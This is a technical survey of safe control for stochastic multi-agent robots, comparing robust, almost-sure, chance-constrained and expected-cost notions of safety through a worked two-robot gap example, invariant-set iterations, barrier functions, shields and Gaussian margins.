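# Keeping stochastic multi-agent systems inside a safe set: chance constraints, invariant sets and shields

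## The control problem and the meanings of "staying safe"

Safe control is the branch of control theory concerned with keeping machines out of certain situations while they work. Warehouse robots must not run into each other, a drone must not hit a wall, and two aircraft must stay at least a prescribed distance apart. A controller is the rule that turns measurements into the machine's next move. Careful geometry is not enough to design a controller, because machines don't move exactly as commanded. Wheels slip, wind pushes drones off course, and position readings are off by a few centimetres. Engineers usually model these effects as random noise, and they call a system stochastic if its motion depends on noise. If several machines share a space, the system is also multi-agent, and each machine has to leave room for the noise in the others' motion as well as its own.

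Researchers have developed several families of methods for this problem, and these differ both in technique and in what "safe" means. Across their papers, the word refers to at least five different guarantees, and a system that meets one can badly violate another.

### The model

Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, describe a stochastic system by one equation:

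x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t), d(t))

The state x(t) is a list of numbers that describes the whole system at time step t. The control input u(t) is what the controller does at that step, and d(t) is the noise, which is assumed to have the same distribution at every step. F is the fixed rule that gives the next state from these three. The controller reads x(t) and chooses u(t) before the noise arrives, so it must act without knowing the value of d(t), though its designer may know the distribution.

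A function h defines the safe set, and a state x is safe when h(x) ≥ 0. For a drone near a wall, h could be the distance to the wall minus the smallest distance the operator accepts, so h is negative when the drone is too close. Unlike a yes-or-no label, h also measures how much room is left, and some of the methods depend on that.

With several agents, the state becomes a joint state that lists every agent's numbers. In *MAMPS*, Zhang, Bastani and Kumar (2019) describe each robot by four numbers, two for position and one each for speed and heading. Each robot's action is an acceleration and a steering angle. The joint state also includes the positions of the robots' goals and of the obstacles, so ten robots with ten goals and five obstacles require 70 numbers. (Their robots move without noise, but the joint state would be defined the same way with it.) The joint state is safe only if every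 robot keeps a minimum distance from every other robot and every obstacle. Ten robots form 45 pairs, and the joint state is unsafe if even one pair is too close. The joint state's score h is the smallest of all the individual margins.

*Hybrid Safety Verification of Multi-Agent Systems using $\psi$-Weighted CBFs and PAC Guarantees* (2025) extends the same construction to noisy agents and requires the system to stay inside all the pairwise safe sets at once for a finite time with high probability.

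In the model of *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026), each agent picks from its own set of controls using its own policy (another word for a controller), but the system's motion depends on all the agents' choices together. So whether a robot's left turn is safe may depend on what its neighbour does at the same instant.

### Why a computer cannot list the states

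For a system with few states, such as a small board game, a computer can work out which states are safe. It marks the bad states, then marks every state from which no move is sure to avoid a marked one. It repeats the second step until it finds no new states to mark, and the states left unmarked are safe.

Positions and speeds are real numbers, so their possible values cannot all be listed. The usual approach is to lay a grid over the state space and let each grid point represent the states around it. This introduces an error that must be bounded. Gao, Johansson and Xie (2019), in *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets*, prove that their approximation converges for finite horizons. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, derive bounds on a controller's safety under gridding errors. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled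 Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) includes an explicit error term based on a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a quantity can change with distance. If the probability of staying safe changes by at most L per metre, and no state lies more than r metres from a grid point, then using the value at the nearest grid point gives an error of at most L times r.

A finer grid shrinks the error but needs many more points. If each of a robot's four numbers can take 100 values, one robot has 100 million combinations, two robots have 10^16, and ten have 10^80. Zhang and colleagues remark that verification "quickly becomes intractable" once the state has to include obstacles or other agents. Their method checks only the state that the robots are about to enter, instead of classifying all states in advance.

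### Two robots and a gap

A much smaller system shows where the methods differ. Two robots drive one behind the other, and the gap between them must stay between 1 m and 3 m. Below 1 m they risk a collision, and above 3 m they lose contact. Only the gap matters, so its length in metres, g, serves as the joint state. The safe set is the interval from 1 to 3. The function h(g) is the smaller of g − 1 and 3 − g, so it equals 1 at a gap of 2 m and 0 at either edge of the set.

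At each step the gap changes by a control move u, which is the combined effect of what the two robots do, and by noise w:

g(t+1) = g(t) + u(t) + w(t)

The noise follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 m. Most of the time it shifts the gap by less than 10 cm. But a Gaussian variable has no largest value, so shifts of half a metre and two metres are both possible, though the first is extremely rare and the second rarer still.

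Two variants each change one thing. In the bounded-noise variant, the noise never exceeds 0.6 m, or six standard deviations, in either direction, so an observer could not distinguish it from the original noise in a test drive of ordinary length. In the limited-control variant, the robots can change the gap by at most 0.5 m per step, so a large disturbance may take more than one step to correct.

### Five promises

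The table compares the five meanings of "safe". H is the horizon, the number of steps the guarantee covers. The horizon risk ε is the permitted probability of leaving the safe set at least once in those steps, and the per-step risk δ is the permitted probability of leaving it in a single step.

| Promise | Condition | For the two robots |
|---|---|---|
| Safe under every disturbance (robust) | Every state is safe, for every sequence of disturbances within a fixed bound | No series of shifts of up to 0.6 m can push the gap out of the interval |
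| Almost surely safe | P(every state is safe) = 1 | Runs in which the gap leaves the interval have total probability zero |
| Safe over a horizon | P(x(0), …, x(H) are all safe) ≥ 1 − ε | At least a share 1 − ε of all runs stay inside from start to finish |
| Safe at each step | From every safe state, P(the next state is safe) ≥ 1 − δ | Whatever the gap is now, it is outside at the next step with probability at most δ |
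| Safe on average | Expected number of unsafe steps ≤ b | Over many runs, the gap spends at most b steps per run outside |

Robust safety does not involve probabilities. The designer needs to know how large a disturbance can get, but not how often it gets that large. Plain Gaussian noise is unbounded, so for the robots only the bounded-noise variant allows this guarantee.

Almost-sure safety allows for noise with a known distribution but requires violations to have probability zero. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, study a version in which the system may suffer at most Δ units of damage in a single run, with probability one. Setting Δ to zero forbids all damage. They work with finitely many states, and for each state and action they compute the smallest budget that still guarantees compliance. The calculation uses the worst next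 state that has positive probability, so a one-in-a-billion transition counts as much as one that happens half the time. The budget also means that the controller needs memory. In one of their examples, a move to the left earns a reward and does one unit of damage, and the best policy goes left exactly Δ times before it turns right. A controller that uses only the current state cannot do this, because the state is the same each time.

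Mestres and colleagues adopt safety over a horizon in their 2025 paper. Control theorists call this a joint chance constraint because a single probability covers all the steps together. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) also uses a chance constraint, on the grounds that it captures the effect of noise better than the all-or-nothing notion of safety from deterministic control.

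Per-step safety concerns only the next step, which makes it much easier to work with. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) uses this definition, requiring the controller to choose at each step an input for which h of the next state is non-negative with a prescribed probability. Some authors use the term in a weaker sense, requiring that the state at each time be safe with a certain probability, as judged from the start of the run. A run may then leave the safe set and come back, because the constraint limits only the share of runs that are outside at each time. Gao and colleagues distinguish their definition, which concerns whole trajectories, from earlier ones of this weaker type.

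Reinforcement learning, which trains controllers by trial and error, often defines safety on average. The designer assigns a cost to violations and limits the expected total. This limit is called an expected-cost constraint. In the table's version, each unsafe step has a cost of one, so the constraint limits the expected number of unsafe steps.

### Which promise implies which

Robust safety implies almost-sure safety, as long as the noise stays within its bound. The converse also holds, apart from a technicality. Suppose the gap stayed safe for every value of the noise except exactly 0.3 m. A continuous random variable takes that exact value with probability zero, so the system would be almost surely safe without being robustly safe. Engineers rarely worry about such cases. Almost-sure safety implies horizon safety for every H and every ε, and it means the expected number of violations is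 zero.

Per-step safety implies something about the horizon, but the exchange rate is poor. The probability of surviving H steps is a product with one factor for each step: the probability of surviving that step, given survival so far. If the risk from every safe state is at most δ, each factor is at least 1 − δ, and so the chance of staying safe throughout is at least

(1 − δ)^H

This is the first proposition in the 2025 paper by Mestres and colleagues. If the gap between the robots leaves its interval with a probability of 1% at each step, independently of earlier steps, the chance that it never leaves over 1,000 steps is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. That is roughly one run in 23,000. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds. A designer who wants a risk of ε over a horizon of H steps therefore has to choose a far smaller per-step risk δ. The same proposition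 shows that δ ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/H) is sufficient.

Whether a bound on horizon risk implies the same bound on per-step risk depends on which starting states it covers. If a fixed controller keeps the horizon risk below ε from every safe state, it also keeps the risk in the next step below ε from each of those states, because the next step is part of the horizon. This no longer follows if the guarantee covers only one starting state. In one run out of a thousand, the controller may reach a safe state from which the next step fails half the time. This adds only 0.05% to the horizon risk but violates the per-step bound in that state.

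The union bound connects the average number of violations to the risk over the horizon. It states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses it to show that the probability of any violation is at most the sum of the violation probabilities at each step, which equals the expected number of violations. An average of at most 0.01 unsafe steps per run therefore guarantees a horizon risk of at most 1%.

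A looser limit gives no such guarantee. Suppose each run lasts 1,000 steps and the limit is an average of one unsafe step per run. Controller A lets the gap leave the safe range for one step in every run. Controller B keeps the gap inside in 999 runs out of 1,000, but in the remaining run the gap leaves at the first step and never returns. Both average one unsafe step per run, but A violates the constraint in every run and B in only 0.1% of them. B also shows that horizon safety does not imply a low average number of unsafe steps. It meets a horizon risk limit of 1%, yet its average is 100 times a limit of 0.01 unsafe steps per run.

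Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the valid direction to train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone. Their cost function adds slightly less than one for every unsafe state and subtracts a small amount for every safe one. The amounts are set so that an average total of zero or less means at most ε expected violations, and the horizon guarantee follows by the union bound. They note that training algorithms usually discount the future, so a violation at step t counts only γ^t, for some γ a little below one. This lowers the guaranteed probability below 1 − ε by up to εH(1 − γ)/(2γ^H). Discounting combined with a smoother version of the cost performed better in their experiments, so they accepted the shortfall, which a tighter limit can remove.

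### What each camp wants from a guarantee

Robust methods look for a robust controlled invariant set, a region in which some control can always keep the state, whatever the bounded disturbance does. They are attractive because their guarantee does not depend on an estimate of how likely a disturbance is. Castellano and colleagues, who argue for hard constraints in the almost-sure sense, add that ruling out unsafe actions leaves a smaller set to search for good performance. However, robust methods need a bound on the disturbance. In the 2025 paper, Mestres and colleagues object that known bounds are uncommon in practice and make controllers overly cautious, and that standard ways of estimating a robot's position naturally produce unbounded errors. They note that with unbounded noise like that of the two robots, the state eventually leaves the safe set with probability one.

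Chance constraints limit the probability of a violation, per step or over the horizon. Their advocates want to set the risk level and still have a controller that can do useful work. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* argues that demanding certainty often restricts the machine's behaviour too much or leaves it with no admissible action. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey, gives the same two reasons for relaxing strict constraints. For Schmid and colleagues, meeting the probability limit is not enough. A controller that minimises its average cost over all runs, safe and unsafe, can lower that average through failures, since a crashed quadcopter uses no more battery. They therefore count only the cost of the safe runs.

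Expected-cost constraints are popular with people who train controllers, partly because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, according to Wachi and colleagues. An algorithm can therefore optimise a weighted sum of the two. Castellano and colleagues complain that such methods typically satisfy the constraint only in the long run, after a possibly unlimited number of violations during training.

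Probabilistic invariant sets and barrier functions address safety over the whole trajectory. A set is probabilistic controlled invariant if, from every state in it, some control keeps the trajectory inside with at least a stated probability. Gao and colleagues intend it to fix two weaknesses of the robust version, which is overly cautious and cannot handle unbounded noise. They mention air traffic as a use, with each aircraft staying in its safe region with a prescribed probability. A control barrier function limits how fast the safety margin h may shrink. In the probabilistic form of Mestres and colleagues, h at the next step must be at least a fixed fraction of its current value, with probability at least 1 − δ. Meeting this condition at each step gives a probabilistic safety guarantee over the horizon.

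Shields leave the main controller alone for as long as possible. In the method of Zhang and colleagues, a learned policy drives the robots, and a backup controller, which in their example simply brakes, takes over when the next state would be one from which braking could no longer prevent a collision. People who favour shields want to use any controller, however it was trained, and get safety from a separate component that interferes as little as possible. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, describe the classical shield as guaranteeing both that nothing bad ever happens and that the controller keeps the greatest possible freedom. They show that shields cannot preserve both guarantees at full strength once the specification allows something bad to happen with an acceptable probability.

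## Guarantees against every disturbance

Robust control keeps a system safe against every disturbance up to a fixed size. One reason for such a strict standard is that some failures, such as a collision between two robots, cannot be undone. An operator who cannot accept even one collision gains little from a promise that collisions will be rare.

The operator may not know how rare large disturbances are. In the gap example, Gaussian noise shifts the gap by more than 0.6 m about twice in a billion steps. At ten steps a second, the first such shift would occur after 19 months on average. A designer who needs the probability of such a shift has to fit a curve to the small shifts seen in testing and then rely on that curve far outside the data.

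A robust guarantee needs only a bound on the disturbance, which may follow from the top speed of the motors or the strongest wind in which the operator allows flights. The disturbances do not have to be independent. Real gusts often push the same way for several steps, and the guarantee holds even if every disturbance pushes the same way.

*On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes* (Bertsekas and Rhodes, 1971) recommends guarding against every possible disturbance when engineers can describe the disturbances more easily than their probabilities, or when they must meet a tolerance with certainty. Its examples are chemical plants and spacecraft re-entry, and it covers a fixed number of steps. *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control* (Bertsekas, 1972) examines when a controller can keep the state in a region forever. Bertsekas acknowledged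 the drawback that this formulation treats all states inside the region as equally good and all violations as equally bad. Blanchini's survey *Set invariance in control* (1999) covers the use of such regions in analysing and designing controllers.

### The largest set that a controller can hold

A set is robust controlled invariant if, from every state in it, some permitted control keeps the next state in the set for every disturbance within the bound. This condition covers only one step, but a controller that chooses such a control at every step keeps the system in the set forever.

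The safe set is often not invariant. A drone 10 cm from a wall and flying towards it at full speed has not violated any constraint, but no control can stop it in time. The designer therefore looks for the largest invariant set inside the safe set. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) explains that a single largest set always exists, because the union of invariant sets is itself invariant. Each state in the union can keep using the control that worked in its original set.

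Bertsekas's algorithm finds this set much as a computer would for a small board game, by discarding states:

1. Start with the whole safe set, R₀.
2. For each state in the current set Rᵢ, check whether some permitted control leads back into Rᵢ for every disturbance within the bound.
3. Discard the states that fail. The rest form Rᵢ₊₁.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no state fails.

In the notation of the general model, one pass computes

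Rᵢ₊₁ = {x in Rᵢ : some permitted u gives F(x, u, d) in Rᵢ for every d within the bound}

A second pass is necessary because a state survives the first if it can reach some safe state, but the first pass may discard that safe state. After i passes, the set contains the states from which a controller can guarantee safety for i steps. When a pass discards nothing, the remaining states form the largest invariant set, and if no states remain, no controller can give the guarantee. More than fifty years later, *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (2026) uses the same shrinking iteration for systems with no control left to choose.

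*Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (Rungger and Tabuada, 2016) collects, for each state, all the controls that lead back into the largest invariant set whatever the disturbance. The designer can pick the control from this collection that is fastest or uses the least energy without weakening the guarantee. Every controller that robustly enforces the constraints must choose from the same collection.

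### The gap between the robots

For the two robots, let U be the largest change they can make to the gap in one step, and W the largest disturbance. The noise arrives after the robots have moved, so the gap they aim for, g + u, must lie at least W inside both edges of the interval, between 1 + W and 3 − W. Such a target exists only if the interval is at least 2W wide. The robots must also be able to reach such a target from everywhere in the interval. From the upper edge, a gap of 3 m, they have to close the gap by at least W, so U must be at least W.

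An interval is thus invariant exactly when U ≥ W and its width is at least 2W. In the bounded-noise variant, W is 0.6 m and the robots' moves have no limit. The interval is 2 m wide, more than the required 1.2 m, so the algorithm stops after one pass without discarding anything. At a gap of 2.8 m, the safe moves are those that reduce the gap by 0.4 to 1.2 m.

Now combine the bounded noise with the limited control, so that W is 0.6 m and U is 0.5 m. The algorithm discards everything in six passes:

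| Pass | Where the robots must aim (m) | Gaps that remain (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1.0 to 3.0 |
| 1 | 1.6 to 2.4 | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| 2 | 1.7 to 2.3 | 1.2 to 2.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 1.3 to 2.7 |
| 4 | 1.9 to 2.1 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| 5 | exactly 2.0 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| 6 | no target exists | none |

Suppose the robots start 2 m apart and hold still during the first step, while the disturbance widens the gap to 2.6 m. At every later step, they close the gap by 0.5 m and the disturbance widens it by 0.6 m. The gap is exactly 3 m after the fifth step and 3.1 m after the sixth.

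When U is smaller than W, no bounded interval is invariant, however wide. Each pass removes W − U from both ends until the interval is narrower than 2W, and the next pass removes the rest, so a wider interval only takes more passes to empty.

### When the iteration does not stop

The algorithm finishes the gap example after a few passes, but on some other systems it never terminates. Rungger and Tabuada give the example of a linear system with two state variables, where the safe set requires the second variable to be at least 26. The first pass raises this limit to 26⅓ and the second to 26⁴⁄₉. Later passes bring it closer to 26.5 but never reach it. Stopping early is unsafe because every intermediate set contains states from which a disturbance can eventually force a violation.

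Bertsekas constructed a system with a single state variable in which, from certain states, a controller can keep the state inside the region for any number of steps fixed in advance, but not for ever. The algorithm's sets then shrink towards a limit that is too large, because it includes those states. He also proved that a compactness condition rules this out. For continuous dynamics with additive disturbances, it is enough that the sets of permitted states and controls are closed and bounded. With finitely many states and controls, the algorithm always stops.

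One remedy, due to Blanchini, is to require that each step lead into a slightly shrunken copy of the current set. It works if the safe set contains a suitable convex set around the origin. Rungger and Tabuada instead run the iteration with a disturbance larger than the real one by a small amount ρ, and stop when a pass trims the set by no more than ρ. This is easy to see for convex sets, where the controller can return to the previous set with ρ to spare and the new set is at most ρ smaller. Against the real disturbance, the controller can therefore always return to the new set. The computation ends, and the resulting set is invariant, though slightly smaller than the largest invariant set.

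### A game against nature

Bertsekas and Rhodes describe the worst case as a game in which "nature", an adversary, picks the disturbances to push the system out of its target. Nature chooses the starting state, the controller chooses a control, nature chooses a disturbance, and so on to the end of the horizon. Each player knows all earlier moves. The order matters because nature knows the control when it chooses the disturbance, and the controller can no longer change it. If the two robots could see each disturbance before they moved, a control limit of 0.5 m would let them cancel all but 0.1 m of it.

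The solution works backwards in time. Shrinking the last permitted set to leave room for the last disturbance gives the states the controller may aim for. The set for the step before contains every state that satisfies the constraints and from which some control reaches one of these states. Repeating this back to the start gives one set per time step, a sequence that Bertsekas and Rhodes call a target tube. The controller can keep the rest of the trajectory within the constraints from any state inside the tube, but disturbances can force a violation from any state outside it.

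The table for the gap lists such a tube in reverse order. It shows that a short task does not need an invariant set. Robots with a control limit of 0.5 m have none, but they can guarantee five safe steps from any gap between 1.5 and 2.5 m. In continuous time, the same game leads to the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, a partial differential equation that engineers usually solve on a grid.

### Planning inside a tube

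Model predictive control plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again from the new state. A fully robust version would have to prepare a response to every disturbance sequence. With only two possible disturbances per step, a 20-step plan would have to cover about a million sequences.

Tube-based predictive control avoids this by splitting the motion into a nominal path, which the system would follow without disturbances, and a deviation from that path. The planner computes the nominal path, and a fixed feedback rule corrects the deviation. If the disturbance is bounded and the feedback is stable, the system stays within a tube of fixed size around the nominal path. The planner can then ignore the disturbance, provided it shrinks the safe set by the size of the tube and reserves enough control for the corrections. *Robustifying Model Predictive Control of Uncertain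 Linear Systems with Chance Constraints* (Wang, Hoang and Gros, 2024) describes this scheme before adapting it to random noise.

For the two robots, let e be the difference between the actual and the nominal gap, and let the feedback remove a fraction k of it at each step. The deviation follows

e(t+1) = (1 − k) e(t) + w(t)

With disturbances of at most 0.6 m, the deviation from the nominal gap never exceeds 0.6/k if it starts at zero. Full correction (k = 1) gives a tube of 0.6 m on either side, so the nominal gap may range from 1.6 to 2.4 m. With k = 0.8 the tube grows to 0.75 m on either side, and the nominal gap has to stay between 1.75 and 2.25 m. With k = 0.5 the tube would be 1.2 m on either side, too wide for the allowed interval of 1 to 3 m. Reducing k does not reduce the largest correction, which is k times 0.6/k, or 0.6 m. Robots that can move 0.8 m per step therefore have 0.2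 m left for the planned motion.

Wang and colleagues trace the field to two methods that appeared at almost the same time. The first starts each new plan from the nominal state and uses a tube of constant size. The second starts from the actual state and uses a tube that begins at zero size and grows with each step. They cite an argument that the first method makes it easier to prove that a feasible plan will still exist at the next step.

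The size of the tube is harder to calculate for nonlinear systems. In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, Li and Bastani (2019) estimate it by simulating many noisy trajectories and fitting a box around the states at each step. This handles more systems, but the guarantee holds only with high probability.

### Checking one state at a time

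The shrinking iteration examines the whole safe set before the system moves. A control barrier function allows the controller to check only the state it is in. In its deterministic form, the condition requires a control for which

h(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − α) h(x(t))

for every disturbance within the bound, where α is a constant above zero and at most one. If h is non-negative now, it is non-negative at the next step, and by repetition for ever. With α = 1 the condition only demands that the next state be safe. Smaller values force the system to slow down as it approaches the edge.

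The check takes little computation, but it works only if a suitable control exists at every state where h is non-negative, which means those states must form an invariant set. The designer has to prove this in advance, so the barrier function still leaves the problem that the iteration was meant to solve.

At a gap of 2 m, h equals 1, and a disturbance of 0.6 m can reduce it to 0.4 even if the robots aim for the middle. The condition there therefore requires 1 − α ≤ 0.4, or α ≥ 0.6. A designer who chose α = 0.5 for smoother motion would find no permitted control in the safest state. With α = 0.6 the condition can be met everywhere, but it is stricter than invariance. At 2.8 m, the robots must close the gap by 0.48 to 1.12 m, whereas invariance alone allowed 0.4 to 1.2 m. If their control limit is 0.5 m, the condition fails at the edges for every α, which agrees with the iteration.

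The roboticists Li Wang, Aaron Ames and Magnus Egerstedt developed barrier certificates for teams of robots with limited acceleration. For such robots the distance between them is a poor choice of h, because two robots can be well apart and still be closing too fast to stop. Their function for a pair of robots takes braking into account:

h = √(2a(d − D)) − v

Here d is the distance between the robots, D the minimum distance, v their closing speed and a the sum of their maximum accelerations. The square root is the highest closing speed from which the robots can still stop in time. If each robot can brake at 1 m/s² and d exceeds D by 1 m, this speed is 2 m/s.

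Each pair of robots contributes one linear inequality on their accelerations. An optimiser selects the accelerations closest to those the robots' task calls for, subject to all the inequalities. Ten robots give 45 inequalities, and a computer can solve a problem of that size many times a second. The basic certificates assume motion without noise, so bounded disturbances require an extra margin. Even if each inequality can be satisfied on its own, there may be no set of accelerations that satisfies all 45 at once.

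### Larger systems

The size of problem that exact methods can handle depends on how the computer stores the set. For linear systems, the set is usually stored as a polytope, a region bounded by flat faces, each described by one linear inequality. Houska, Müller and Villanueva (2025) note in their survey *Polyhedral control design* that the number of inequalities needed to approximate a convex set generally grows exponentially with the dimension. In the worst case, the number also grows exponentially with the number of passes of the iteration.

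The worst case, exponential growth, does not always occur. Rungger and Tabuada saw none when they computed sets for a rotorcraft with four state variables, up to ten obstacles and disturbances of up to 20% of its maximum acceleration. All the computations finished on a single processor core. For much larger problems, Houska and colleagues recast the search for invariant sets as convex optimisation, which they argue can handle polytopes with thousands or even millions of faces and corners.

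Bertsekas and Rhodes had already proposed using ellipsoids, which take fewer numbers to describe. The ten-robot state has 40 dimensions without goals and obstacles, so an ellipsoid takes 860 numbers, 40 for its centre and 820 for its shape. Bertsekas showed that for linear systems with ellipsoidal limits on controls and disturbances, a matrix recursion produces both an invariant ellipsoid and a linear controller for it, provided that the system can be stabilised. However, an ellipsoid leaves out any part of the largest invariant set that does not fit its shape.

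Grids can represent sets of any shape, but each added dimension multiplies the number of cells. *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (Sonmez, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work for systems whose states can be ordered by safety. In cruise control, for instance, the situation is safer when the car ahead is farther away or faster, or when one's own car is slower. If a state belongs to the invariant set, so does every safer state. The computer therefore needs to store only one number for each column of cells, the height up to which the column is safe. It finds that height by repeatedly halving the search range, which takes about 14 checks for a column of 10,000 cells, and a graphics card can process the columns in parallel.

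On a cruise-control problem with three state variables and a billion cells, the new method took 17 milliseconds. An improved version of the previous algorithm took 126 seconds, and the original did not finish within 20 minutes. The new method took between 8 and 70 seconds on grids with 10^14 cells, depending on the problem, and about 5 seconds on a grid with five state variables and 10^11 cells.

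These speed gains are large, but the method removes only one dimension from the stored table. For the ten-robot grid of 10^80 cells, the table would still have 10^78 entries. The ordering requirement also limits where the method applies. Even the gap between the two robots doesn't satisfy it, because a longer gap reduces the risk of a collision but increases the risk of losing contact.

Sonmez and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated left turn across traffic, where a car waits for one oncoming vehicle to pass and then turns before the next arrives. They computed one set for each oncoming vehicle and checked whether the car was in both. Whenever a vehicle's measured speed changed by more than 0.2 m/s, the computer recalculated that vehicle's set on a grid of 10^10 cells. This took 62 to 77 milliseconds on average, less than the controller's 100-millisecond cycle. Being in both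 sets does not guarantee safety, since one may require the car to brake while the other requires it to accelerate. The controller also penalizes leaving the sets rather than forbidding it, so the demonstration has no formal guarantee. Providing one would require a hard constraint or a backup controller.

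## Limits on how often the system may leave the safe set

Robust methods need a bound on the noise, and Gaussian noise has none. The designer can instead accept that the system will sometimes leave the safe set, and limit how often it does. The controller then uses the allowed risk where it gains the most speed or saves the most energy.

Engineers who plan trajectories mostly use a chance constraint to limit how often the system may leave the safe set, while researchers who train controllers by trial and error mostly use an expected-cost constraint.

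### Chance constraints

The idea comes from business planning. *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) presented it as a way to plan over time under uncertainty. A year earlier, Charnes and Cooper had applied it with Gifford Symonds to the production of heating oil. An oil company can plan to meet demand with a stated probability, since it cannot stock enough for every conceivable winter. *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (Charnes and Cooper, 1963) gave conditions under which such a problem becomes an ordinary optimisation problem with no random quantities.

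Robots need chance constraints partly because they optimise their plans. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, point out that the optimal plan usually runs along the edge of what the constraints permit, so even a slight disturbance can cause a violation. Their main example is a small passenger aircraft that flies from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts by way of a scenic area. The passengers set two separate risk limits, a 1% chance of missing one of their goals and a 0.0001% chance of entering a no-fly zone or a storm.

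Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, call chance constraints a compromise with the requirement that a constraint hold for every value of the uncertain data. They warn that these constraints are often hard to compute with. Sometimes the only way to check one is to simulate many runs, and a smaller permitted risk requires more of them. The decisions that satisfy the constraint may also form a non-convex set, in which an optimiser can get stuck at a poor solution. A single linear constraint with Gaussian noise has neither problem, so robot planners often use it.

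### The Gaussian margin

A linear constraint has the form a·x ≤ b, which means that a weighted sum of the state's numbers must not exceed b. If the state is Gaussian, so is the weighted sum. Let μ be its mean and s its standard deviation, and let z(δ) be the number of standard deviations above the mean that a Gaussian variable exceeds with probability δ. The sum then exceeds μ + z(δ)s with probability δ, so

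P(a·x ≤ b) ≥ 1 − δ exactly when μ + z(δ)s ≤ b

The condition on the right contains no random quantity. The planner keeps the mean at least z(δ) standard deviations inside the limit and otherwise plans as if there were no noise.

Suppose the two robots should drive as close together as possible. At every step the controller aims for a gap of 1 metre plus a margin m, so the gap becomes 1 + m + w, where w is the noise. The gap falls below 1 metre if w is less than −m. (The upper edge of the interval is too far away to matter.) The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, so the margin has to be 0.1 z(δ) metres. Exits are independent because the controller re-aims at each step, so the chance of at least one exit in 1,000 steps is 1 − (1 − δ)^1000.

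| Per-step risk δ | z(δ) | Margin (m) | Chance of at least one exit in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.23 | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.31 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 0.37 | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 4.26 | 0.43 | 1% |

Limiting the risk to 1% per step requires a margin of 0.23 m. Limiting it to 1% over all 1,000 steps requires a per-step risk of about 0.001%, which increases the margin to 0.43 m. This thousandfold cut in per-step risk less than doubles the margin because the tail of a Gaussian distribution falls off quickly. The margins would have to be much larger if the distribution had heavier tails or were unknown to the designer.

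The difference from worst-case planning is larger when the robots correct their errors slowly. A feedback rule that removes only half the deviation at each step needed a robust tube of 1.2 m on either side, too wide for the interval. That figure is for the case where every disturbance pushes the same way. Independent disturbances partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the error settles at 0.115 m, and a margin of 0.27 m keeps the risk at any given time to 1%.

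Gaussian noise can also require corrections that the motors cannot deliver, so Ono and colleagues limit the probability that the control reaches its maximum.

Obstacles make planning harder because a robot avoiding a box must be beyond at least one of the box's faces, which is not a single linear constraint. Ono and colleagues search over the choice of faces, discarding whole groups of choices once they can show that none would improve on the best plan found so far. Other planners draw a line between the robot and the obstacle and require the robot to stay on its own side, which takes less computation but is only an approximation.

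Where no formula applies, a planner can draw random samples of the noise and look for a plan that satisfies the constraint for all of them. This works for any distribution the computer can sample from. Nemirovski and Shapiro calculate that one such method needs 285,063 samples for a problem with 200 decision variables, a permitted risk of 1%, and 99% confidence that the plan stays within that risk. The number grows at least in inverse proportion to the permitted risk, so a risk of 0.001% would require too many samples for most robots.

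### What a stricter limit means

A designer can set a stricter limit by choosing a smaller δ. Reducing δ from 1% to 0.1% per step adds 8 cm to the robots' margin. The permitted risk can also depend on the state. In Wang, Bahreinian and Tron (2020), *Chance Constraint Robust Control with Control Barrier Functions*, the permitted risk falls to zero at the edge of the safe set, which works only if the noise there cannot push the robot outwards.

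A designer can also replace separate limits with a joint one, as *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965) did for planning problems with several constraints. For the two robots, this is the change from 0.23 m to 0.43 m. Both versions can be called "99% safe", so the percentage means little unless the designer states which steps and which pairs of robots it covers.

With either change, the constraint still counts a gap of 0.99 m and a head-on crash as one violation each. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure that financial analysts use for large losses, takes severity into account. At the 1% level, it is the average loss over the worst 1% of outcomes. For the robots, the loss is the shortfall L = 1 − g, which is positive when the gap is too short. The constraint requires the CVaR of L to be at most zero, so the shortest 1% of gaps must average at least 1 m.

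A CVaR limit of this kind always implies the chance constraint. The probability of a violation is the average of a step function that equals 0 when L is negative and 1 when L is positive. In their derivation, Nemirovski and Shapiro replace the step with a ramp, max(0, 1 + L/t), for some positive t. The ramp is never below the step, so if its average is at most δ, the probability of a violation is too. Unlike the step, the ramp is convex, so an optimiser can find the best solution when the rest of the problem is convex. The ramp gives the tightest bound of any convex function that can replace the step like this, and choosing the best t turns the condition into the CVaR limit.

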